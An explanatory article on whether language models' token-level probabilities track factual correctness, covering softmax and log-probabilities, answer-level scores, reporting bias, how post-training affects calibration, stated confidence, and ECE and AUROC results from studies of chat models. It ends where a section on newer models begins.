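# Token probability and factual correctness in language models

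## What a token-level confidence score is

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the token that ends up in the text is called its token probability, or token-level confidence score. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read these scores, and some companies provide them to customers. People who work with the models disagree about whether a high score means a statement is likely to be true, as the word "confidence" suggests.

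One such disagreement arose in early 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in a thread about Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a post presenting 200 lines of code that train and run a toy language model. One commenter granted that a model has an internal confidence score but wrote that it has "NOTHING to do with how correct the answer is" and reflects only "how often the same words came together" in the training text. Someone replied that the score would still be "interesting information to have access to". People who read model output already try to learn what a made-up answer looks like, and the score might help them even if it does not always match reality.

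The comment claims that the score is based only on word counts and that it is a bad guide to truth. Either claim could be true without the other. If people write true things more often than false ones, a score based only on word counts could still be higher for true statements. A score could also be a bad guide to truth for reasons that have little to do with word counts. Judging either claim takes some knowledge of how a model computes the score.

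### From text to a probability

A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. Karpathy's toy model, which learns to invent first names, has a vocabulary of 27 tokens: the letters a to z and one that marks where a name begins and ends. Commercial models have around 100,000. A separate program, the tokeniser, builds their vocabularies by merging character sequences that often appear together, so "the" becomes a single token while rare words are split into pieces.

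When a tokeniser splits a word into pieces, the word's probability has to be calculated from the probabilities of the pieces. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give the example of "probability" split into "prob" and "ability". To score the word, one multiplies the probability of the first piece by the probability of the second piece given the first. This is not quite right for many well-known models, including the GPT family, because their tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends. "Canberra", for example, could be the whole word or the start of "Canberran". Pimentel and Meister derive a correction from the probabilities of tokens that start a new word. Applying it to two earlier linguistic analyses changed the measured quantities by a statistically significant amount but did not change the conclusions.

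To compute probabilities, the model converts the text so far into a sequence of token numbers and runs them through a long calculation. Training adjusts the constants in this calculation, which are called parameters. The toy model has 4,192 parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions. The calculation doesn't look up stored counts of word pairs. It ends with one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely.

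A formula called softmax then converts logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every result lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Only the differences between logits count: adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. So a token's probability always depends on its competitors, and it can fall simply because some other token's logit went up.

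Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a next-token probability of 0.62 to Canberra, 0.30 to Sydney, and 0.08 to all other tokens combined. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats each city name as one token.) Canberra's logit is then higher than Sydney's by the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.30, about 0.73.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". Canberra's is ln 0.62, about −0.48, and Sydney's is ln 0.30, about −1.20. A token with a probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and each halving of the probability subtracts about 0.69. Before training, Karpathy's toy model gives each of its 27 tokens roughly the same probability, so each has a log-probability of about −3.3. Software uses logarithms because multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon produces numbers too small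 for a computer to store, while their logarithms can just be added.

If the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), it will write Canberra every time. If it samples according to the probabilities, it will write Sydney in three runs out of ten, with a score of 0.30 for the wrong answer. A setting called temperature divides every logit before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the logits for Canberra and Sydney doubles. Counting only those two cities, Canberra's share rises from 67% to 81%, although the model itself has not changed. Scores computed at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

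Some companies do not release token probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that users can often approximate them by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

### From tokens to a whole answer

Most answers are longer than one token, and a user who wants a single number has to combine several. Each token probability already takes into account the question and the part of the answer before it, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer in that exact wording. This is the answer probability. For an answer of two tokens with (invented) probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the common options come out like this:

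| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability (product) | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Length-normalised mean | √(0.8 × 0.5) | 0.63 |
| Lowest token | smaller of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| First token | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product of the token probabilities tends to shrink as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, so a long answer can get a low score even when every token has a high probability. The length-normalised mean removes this effect by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of their average log-probability. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) credits Malinin and Gales with popularising this method in 2020, and calls it an ad hoc solution. The reciprocal of this mean is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

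Length normalisation gives every token equal weight, whether or not it carries the fact. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that one unusual word can therefore lower the score of a sound answer. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 and an odd but harmless adjective has 0.01, the geometric mean drops from 0.95 to 0.60. In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise the reverse concern, that a long run of high-probability words can hide an uncertain one. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.30 still have a geometric mean of 0.93, though the date may be the only thing the user wanted to know.

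There is some evidence that low average uncertainty can hide a very uncertain stretch, and that answers with such a stretch are more likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues took answers with low average uncertainty and split them by how far the most uncertain stretch stood out from the rest. When it stood out a lot, 55% of the answers were wrong, compared with 22% when it stood out little. The answers where it stood out a lot were also slightly more uncertain on average, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

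The lowest-token score rates an answer by its least probable token. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applies such scores to computer code written by models, offers the intuition that a single low-confidence token may be enough to show that an answer is unreliable. The drawback is that a harmless adjective can set the score for the whole answer if the model gave it a low probability.

The first-token score uses the probability of the answer's first token. In a short factual answer, that token often determines which person or place the model will name, and the later tokens only complete the name. The score works well for "Canberra" but less well for an answer that starts with "New", which could become "New York", "New Delhi" or "New Zealand".

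All of these scores use only the probability of the token that the model wrote. Entropy uses the whole distribution and measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. If Canberra has probability 0.62, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.08, the entropy is 0.86 nats. If Canberra stays at 0.62 but the other 0.38 is spread evenly over 38 tokens, the entropy rises to 2.05 nats. Entropy therefore distinguishes a few competing cities from a single leading token with no clear runner-up, even though Canberra's probability is the same in both cases.

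Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, combine the two ideas. They skip spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content, keep the 100 likeliest candidates there, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

A score of 1 means that one token has all the probability, and 0 means that the probability is spread evenly over the hundred tokens. The two Canberra examples score 0.81 and 0.56.

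A model's confidence in its answer depends on the formula used to compute it and, possibly more, on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, then measured the length-normalised score of those same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 when only the question and the label "Answer:" came before the answer. It was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The answers were identical in both cases, so their correctness had not changed. A plausible reason for the gap is that a chat model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to starting with "Canberra" alone, even when it would have named the right city.

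### Stated confidence, training and correctness

A chatbot can also write "I am 73% sure" when someone asks. The percentage is generated text rather than a token probability, and the model computes token probabilities for the characters "73%" as it does for everything else it writes. Researchers treat the two as separate measurements. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for instance, compares them with each other, with the model's hedging phrases, and with how often it repeats an answer over ten tries.

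The confidence percentage a model states is not a readout of its token probabilities, and the two overlap less than one might expect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, mostly on trivia questions. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Changing the activity at that line break shifted the stated confidence. Changing it just before the answer, at the position that produces the probabilities for the first answer token, had no effect.

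Token probabilities also depend on the model's stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text, usually from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Karpathy describes it as "a document completer, not a chatbot". Post-training, which turns it into an assistant, typically starts with further training on example conversations. The model then generates responses, people or another program score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The softmax formula stays the same, but post-training changes the parameters and therefore the probabilities. A finding about a base model's scores may not hold for the assistant built from it.

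A claim is factually correct if it agrees with the world, regardless of its wording or how often people write it. Experiments have to use more mechanical tests. Gabriel and Wang had a second language model compare each answer with a list of accepted ones. Kim and Kang's default rule counts an answer as correct if, after some text cleanup, it contains an accepted answer or an accepted answer contains it. A rule like that would pass "Sydney, not Canberra" when the accepted answer is "Canberra". Such grading errors add some noise to any measured link between scores and correctness.

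A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. Karpathy uses the word more loosely, for any plausible invention, including both the name "karia" that his toy model made up and a chatbot's confident falsehood. Both come from drawing likely tokens, and he says the model "has no concept of truth". But an invented name makes no factual claim that could be wrong, and knowing how a model picks its words is not enough to know how often they are true.

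Whether a token-level confidence score indicates factual correctness has to be measured. The first question is whether the score matches the rate at which answers are right (calibration), or at least ranks right answers above wrong ones (ranking ability). If it does neither, the second question is what the score reflects instead.

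## What the probability is a probability of

A token probability is about what comes next in a text, and there is a short argument that this is a different thing from the probability that a claim is true:

1. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, pushes the model's probabilities towards the distribution of its training text.
2. People do not write things at the rate at which they are true.
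3. So the score of an ideal base model estimates what someone would write, and this can differ from the probability that it is true.

### What pretraining optimises

At each position in the training text, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is called cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it.

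Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Australia is" 100 times, followed by Canberra 70 times and Sydney 30 times (again, invented numbers). If the model gives Canberra probability $p$ and Sydney the rest, the average penalty is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The average penalty is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would have a much higher average penalty, 1.39, because its penalty on each Sydney passage would be so large. With any number of candidate tokens, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. The calculation does not depend on which city is the capital.

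The claim about pretraining is right for an ideal model, but most passages longer than a few words occur only once in the training text, or never. There is usually no frequency to copy, so the model has to generalise from similar passages. Its target is something like "what a writer would probably put next, given everything before", which is harder to define than a count.

### Green bananas

How often people write something doesn't match how often it is true. The standard evidence is how they write about bananas. Most ripe bananas are yellow, but writers rarely say so because everyone knows it. They mention the colour when it is unusual, a tendency called reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

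They also asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with word counts from books and with language models' predictions. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour word that most often came before the object's name in books was the typical colour only 44% of the time. RoBERTa picked the typical colour for 43% of these objects and GPT-2 for 40%.

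Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the test on much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM named the typical colour for 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with the human ratings across all objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Without the examples, the largest PaLM model named the typical colour for only 53% of the single-colour objects.

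The banana case is therefore out of date as evidence that models get colours wrong, although Wagner and Abend still cite it that way in 2026. The large models may still be estimating what people write. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", and a person who starts that sentence will probably end it with "yellow", however often other books mention green bananas. Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility that unusual colours seldom appear in text near words like "most". Counts of two-word phrases are a poor estimate of what people write in that context.

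Reporting bias remains a problem where models can't generalise from other examples. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of vision-language models, leaves out colours because models can now handle them, since black looks roughly the same on shoes and horses. Models still do poorly at temporal reasoning. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, and only 0.2% of the training captions involve this kind of reasoning.

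### When predicting text means tracking facts

The colour results suggest a serious objection to the argument. When text answers a question, the answer is usually right, so a model that predicts such text well has to track the facts.

A model with limited memory, trained on a trivia book in which every printed answer is correct, can't reproduce every answer, so on many questions it has to spread its probability over several candidates. To keep cross-entropy low, it should give a candidate 70% on questions where that candidate is the printed answer 70% of the time. Because every printed answer is correct, the candidate is also right 70% of the time, so for this book the probability that an answer is printed equals the probability that it is true.

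Wagner and Abend accept that the two distributions coincide when the training text consists only of faithful reports, but they say this is uncommon. The objection still seriously weakens the popular view, because it shows that a score can come entirely from predicting text and yet be informative about truth. The score should be most informative when the prompt looks like the start of a reliable source and the fact is one that reliable sources write down.

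An ideal base model reproduces the mistakes that writers share. If nine in ten passages repeat a myth in a given context, the model gives the myth a probability of 0.9 in that context. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey in which roughly 80% of American adults said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced those shares would give a flat Earth a probability of 10%, regardless of the evidence.

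The share of writers who give an answer can also understate how likely it is to be true. If 101 people independently answer a two-option question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that copied the spread of their answers would give the majority answer a probability of only about 0.6. There is no general way to convert the share of writers into the probability that an answer is true, because the conversion depends on whether the writers' mistakes are independent, and the score contains no information about that.

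### Three tasks and a biased coin

In their position paper for ICML 2026, Wagner and Abend argue that people confuse three tasks when they read token probabilities as beliefs about the world: estimating the distribution of text, giving the best response to a question, and estimating the probabilities of events. Each task has a different ideal output.

Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. They give no figures, so suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and people who write about coin tosses write "heads" 75% of the time.

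| Task | Ideal probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about the toss as a typical writer would | 0.75 |
| Guess the outcome and be right as often as possible | 1.00 |
| Give the chance that the coin lands heads | 0.60 |

The middle row is the most surprising. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The best strategy is therefore to always guess heads. This gives heads a probability of 1, which is far too high as a measure of confidence in a guess that is right 60% of the time, but any lower probability would lead to more wrong guesses.

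A small change to the prompt can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the ideal probability of "are" is its frequency in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow those words, the best response is always "are", so its ideal probability is close to 1. The same can happen in a base model. If the training text is full of sensible people guessing the tosses of a coin they know is biased towards heads, nearly all of them will write "heads", and a model that matches the text will give "heads" a probability close to 1.

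Post-training pushes much harder in this direction. Its training on example conversations still minimises cross-entropy, but the later training on scores, or rewards, judges one response at a time and ignores how the model spread its probability over the alternatives. Take a group of questions on which the model's leading answer is right 70% of the time and its runner-up 30%, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the model gives its leading answer with probability $p$, the expected reward is

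$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is a straight line that is highest at $p = 1$. The cross-entropy curve for the same 70/30 split is best at $p = 0.7$.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution. With the standard form of this penalty and a starting split of 0.7 to 0.3, the best value of $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\, e^{0.4/\beta}$$

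where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.2$, $p$ is 0.945, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.992. The penalty keeps the score below 1, but the score now depends on a setting that the developer chose, and the leading answer is still right only 70% of the time.

Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who find chat models overconfident and call this a calibration failure are making a "category error". In one of their examples, two models are asked when Mark Bils was born. One gives a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should produce that date every time. Any doubt should appear in the wording of the answer rather than in the probability of generating the date.

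This argument explains why an assistant's scores should be too high, but it describes ideal models. A perfect guesser would give every answer a score of 1, so its scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Real assistants stop short of that, so their scores still vary. Right answers may well score higher than wrong ones, but we can't tell from this argument whether they do.

### Do the scores behave like degrees of belief?

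Degrees of belief should be consistent with one another. Someone who is 80% sure that a golden retriever is a dog should be 20% sure that it isn't, and at least 80% sure that it is a mammal, since all dogs are mammals. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the token probabilities of 12 base models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, satisfy rules like these.

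Raw token probabilities almost inevitably fail such tests, because the total probability is divided among thousands of tokens. One small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", though that ending is true, and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Richardson and colleagues therefore raised each token's odds by an amount that depends on the number of plausible alternatives, and treated the result as the probability that the token is a valid ending.

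For negation, exactly one of "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog" should be true. If the rescaled probabilities of "dog" in the two sentences are $a$ and $b$, the chance that exactly one is true is $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. A model passes if this chance is above 0.5, the value for someone who knows nothing. This happens only when one of the two probabilities is above 0.5 and the other is below it. The 12 models passed in 16% to 23% of cases.

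That pass rate is very low, but the rescaling may explain part of it. A model that gives "dog" 0.40 in the positive sentence and 0.01 in the negated one clearly tells them apart, but fails the test because both numbers are below 0.5. Richardson and colleagues found similar results when they varied one setting of the rescaling, but the pass rate still depends on using 0.5 as the cutoff.

The results on implication are more informative because larger models did worse. Every dog is a mammal, so for a golden retriever, "mammal" should be at least as probable as "dog". The smallest Gemma 3 model gave the broader category the higher probability in 65% of cases, and the 12-billion-parameter model did so in 30%. This is probably because people call a golden retriever a dog far more often than a mammal, and the larger model is better at predicting what people say. Richardson and colleagues warn against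 concluding that larger models reason worse. If the scores estimate what someone would write, there is no reason to expect "mammal" to score at least as high as "dog".

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested two assistants, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, on ten scenarios with known odds, such as rolling a die or drawing a card. They asked for only the result and ran each prompt five times, then five more times with a word such as "fair" or "randomly" added. Both models answered "heads" to every coin toss, with a probability of at least 0.998 even when the prompt said the coin was fair. Both answered "4" to every die roll. GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of 0.92 on a fair die, where the true chance is 0.17. It came closer on a random bingo ball, giving its answer a probability of 0.04 when the true chance was 0.013.

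When the models discussed the same scenarios in words, they described the correct odds, so the information was available to them even though their token probabilities didn't reflect it. Wagner and Abend's account predicts this, since "heads" is a valid response to "Flip a coin" and the request doesn't rule out giving it every time. These prompts have no single right answer, though, so they can't show whether scores separate right answers from wrong ones on factual questions.

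### Asking the model for a probability

Wagner and Abend propose instead that the model write the probability as its answer, which they call second-order prediction. For the coin, the best answer is then "60%", so accuracy doesn't require exaggerating the chance of heads. A model can also be trained to do this directly. Suppose it states a probability $s$ for heads and receives a penalty of $(1-s)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $s^2$ if it lands tails. The expected penalty, $0.6(1-s)^2 + 0.4s^2$, is lowest when $s$ equals the true chance, 0.6, whereas rewarding correct guesses pushes the token probability to 1.

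The abstract on the conference's website calls this "the only theoretically sound method", while the May 2026 version of the paper says "a theoretically sound method". The weaker wording seems right. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, and that listing options with probabilities becomes impractical for long outputs. They argue that better models and training can fix the calibration, whereas training that rewards correct guesses works against calibrated token probabilities.

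Kumaran and colleagues found in experiments on Gemma 3 that the model's stated confidence depends partly on internal activity just after the answer, so it isn't only a stock phrase. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model stating a probability has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That is a fair description of what pretraining alone would teach, but further training can improve stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training made the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B more accurate without making its answers worse.

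The best-known evidence in favour is from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 on three sets of questions, and found that stated confidence often halved the expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers, so lower is better. ChatGPT's error fell from 0.140 to 0.068 on trivia questions. On science questions it fell only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each brought it down to 0.065.

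Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic confidence, which they measured by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed in meaning with the most common one. Different wordings of the same answer therefore counted together. People often cite the result as a win over token probabilities, which the study didn't measure because most of the models didn't provide them. Stated confidence was also not always better at picking out the right answers. On trivia, Claude 1's sampled answers did this better.

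More recent results in favour come from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary chat models built on the same base, across six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, a reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version but still had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246), so better calibration was not just a by-product of better answers. However, the study measured only stated confidence, so it doesn't show that asking a model for its confidence is more reliable than reading its token probabilities.

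Several 2026 comparisons of the two favour the token probabilities:

- According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, and the entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better.
- *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal, but stated confidence was worse at ranking answers in both.
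- Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, had a model classify 200 pieces of market commentary. Choosing the class from the probabilities of candidate phrases gave 88.5% accuracy, against 81.5% for the percentages the model wrote.

In a separate experiment where the true uncertainty was known exactly, Dixon found that the entropy of the raw token probabilities had almost no correlation with it. The correlation rose to 0.74 after Dixon fitted a correction on other cases. The token probabilities did contain information about uncertainty, but extracting it required a set of cases with known answers.

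Whether token probability or stated confidence does better also depends on the prompt used to compute the token probability. Kim and Kang measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For stated confidence, this happened 70% of the time. For token probability, it happened 57% of the time when the prompt was the bare question, and 76% when the same answers were scored after the prompt that had produced them. Changing the prompt reversed which measure did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to be rated, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

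## Calibration and ranking: two ways a score can reflect correctness

A score can reflect correctness by being well calibrated or by ranking right answers above wrong ones. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the answers scored 0.70 are right. A score can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

The difference is easiest to see when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. There is then only one token probability, and the answer's probability can't be split among different wordings.

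### Five answers, three models

Suppose three models answer the same five multiple-choice questions. They all get the first three right and the last two wrong, but they give their answers different probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
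| 4 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| **AUROC** | | 100% | 50% | 58% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between score and accuracy over groups of answers with similar scores, called bins. There are usually ten, and larger bins count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

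Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score. Model C has three answers with a score of 0.95, of which two are right, so the gap is 0.28. It has two answers with a score of 0.55, of which one is right, so the gap is 0.05. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.19.

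Kim and Kang measured ranking with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table gives six pairs of a right and a wrong answer for each model. For Model C, the right answer scores higher in two pairs, lower in one and the same in three, which makes 3.5 out of 6, or 58%.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model like A that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. As a probability of being right, 0.8 is far too high for answers that are always wrong, but rejecting answers scored below 0.85 will catch every mistake.

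Model B, by contrast, is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the mistakes.

Model A's problem is also much easier to fix. A few graded answers are enough to learn that 0.9 means right and 0.8 means wrong, and relabelling the scores doesn't change AUROC if their order stays the same. Relabelling can't help Model B, because all its answers have the same score.

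Some studies report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It combines calibration and ranking in one number, and lower is better. Models A and B get 0.26 and 0.24, so the Brier score alone doesn't show that they fail in opposite ways.

Even a perfectly calibrated score that varies from question to question will usually rank some wrong answers above right ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The chance of a right answer varied evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. They gave all ten answers to a question the same score, equal to the chance of a right answer for that question. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC was 83%.

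A high AUROC can come entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. A score that does only this is still useful for deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

### Before and after post-training

Early results showed poor calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) examined models such as T5, an older question-answering model, and found that the probabilities they gave to candidate answers often differed greatly from how often those answers were right.

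Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results with Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt labeled the options with letters, ended with "Answer:", and left the model to supply the letter. They compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that option was correct.

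In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. These included MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained five worked examples. It was not noticeably better on tasks where the models were more accurate. This is possible because a model can be right only half the time and still be well calibrated if its scores are around 0.5.

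Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested assistants they had trained from these base models on human preferences. The assistants' scores seemed badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two answer options, that temperature lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.86 and a score of 0.90 to 0.71. Since the same temperature largely worked on all three tests, post-training probably made the scores too extreme without destroying the information in them.

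OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, and people still usually cite it. According to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the base model was well calibrated and the assistant was significantly less so. One would expect calibration to worsen if rewards for correct answers push the leading answer's probability towards 1.

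The type of post-training also seems to matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, grouping answers by meaning. The base model and a version trained only on example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences. Training on example responses still minimises cross-entropy, so this also fits the theory.

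Overconfidence also varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. Among answers that GPT-3.5 gave about the same probability, only 55% were correct. This comparison covers only one group of answers on one exam.

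### Fourteen chat models

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models from one company, so their work left open what happens in chat models generally. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 of them, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

- ARC-Challenge, which contains grade-school science questions
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage
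- MMLU
- TruthfulQA
- WinoGrande, where the model works out which person or thing a sentence refers to

The researchers used up to 6,000 questions from each set and asked every question with two phrasings, for a total of about 600,000 prompts. Both phrasings told the model to give only the letter. The model always wrote its most likely token, and the score was the probability of the answer letter. If a response contained no recognisable answer, which happened in 0.3% of cases, the researchers marked it wrong and gave it a score of zero.

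Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21. Plaut and colleagues conclude that calibration does not improve as models become more capable, which is a bit strong for a sample of 14 models. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data don't rule out a substantial improvement.

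The ranking results are much clearer. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. These are eight of the 14 models, with both figures averaged over the five datasets and two phrasings:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
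| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

With Falcon 7B, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one barely more than half the time. But Falcon's accuracy on the questions was also close to chance, so there was little knowledge for its scores to reflect. With GPT-4 Turbo, the right answer scores higher about six times out of seven.

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo got almost the same share of questions right, but their AUROCs differ by 16 percentage points, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC. Plaut and colleagues found only a modest correlation between AUROC and model size (0.58), and the choice between their two prompt phrasings made no significant difference.

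WinoGrande was the hardest dataset for ranking, with an average AUROC of 57.9%, compared with 66.6% to 71.9% on the other four, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 77.7%. The models' accuracy on WinoGrande was ordinary, so difficult questions can't explain the low average. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the dataset's deliberately tricky sentences caused it.

The researchers also tested whether scores like these are useful in practice. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong answer, and got nothing for declining to answer. For each model, the researchers used only 20 graded questions to choose a cutoff, and the model declined to answer whenever its score was below that cutoff. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's result from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

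Falcon 7B improved from −112.9 to −2.7, which is still below the zero a model would get by never answering. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only one point, GPT-4 Turbo barely improved, from 73.3 to 73.6. The scores are most useful when the penalty for mistakes is large and the model makes a fair number of them.

### Newer models

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Two 2026 studies repeat the comparison between base models and assistants on newer models.

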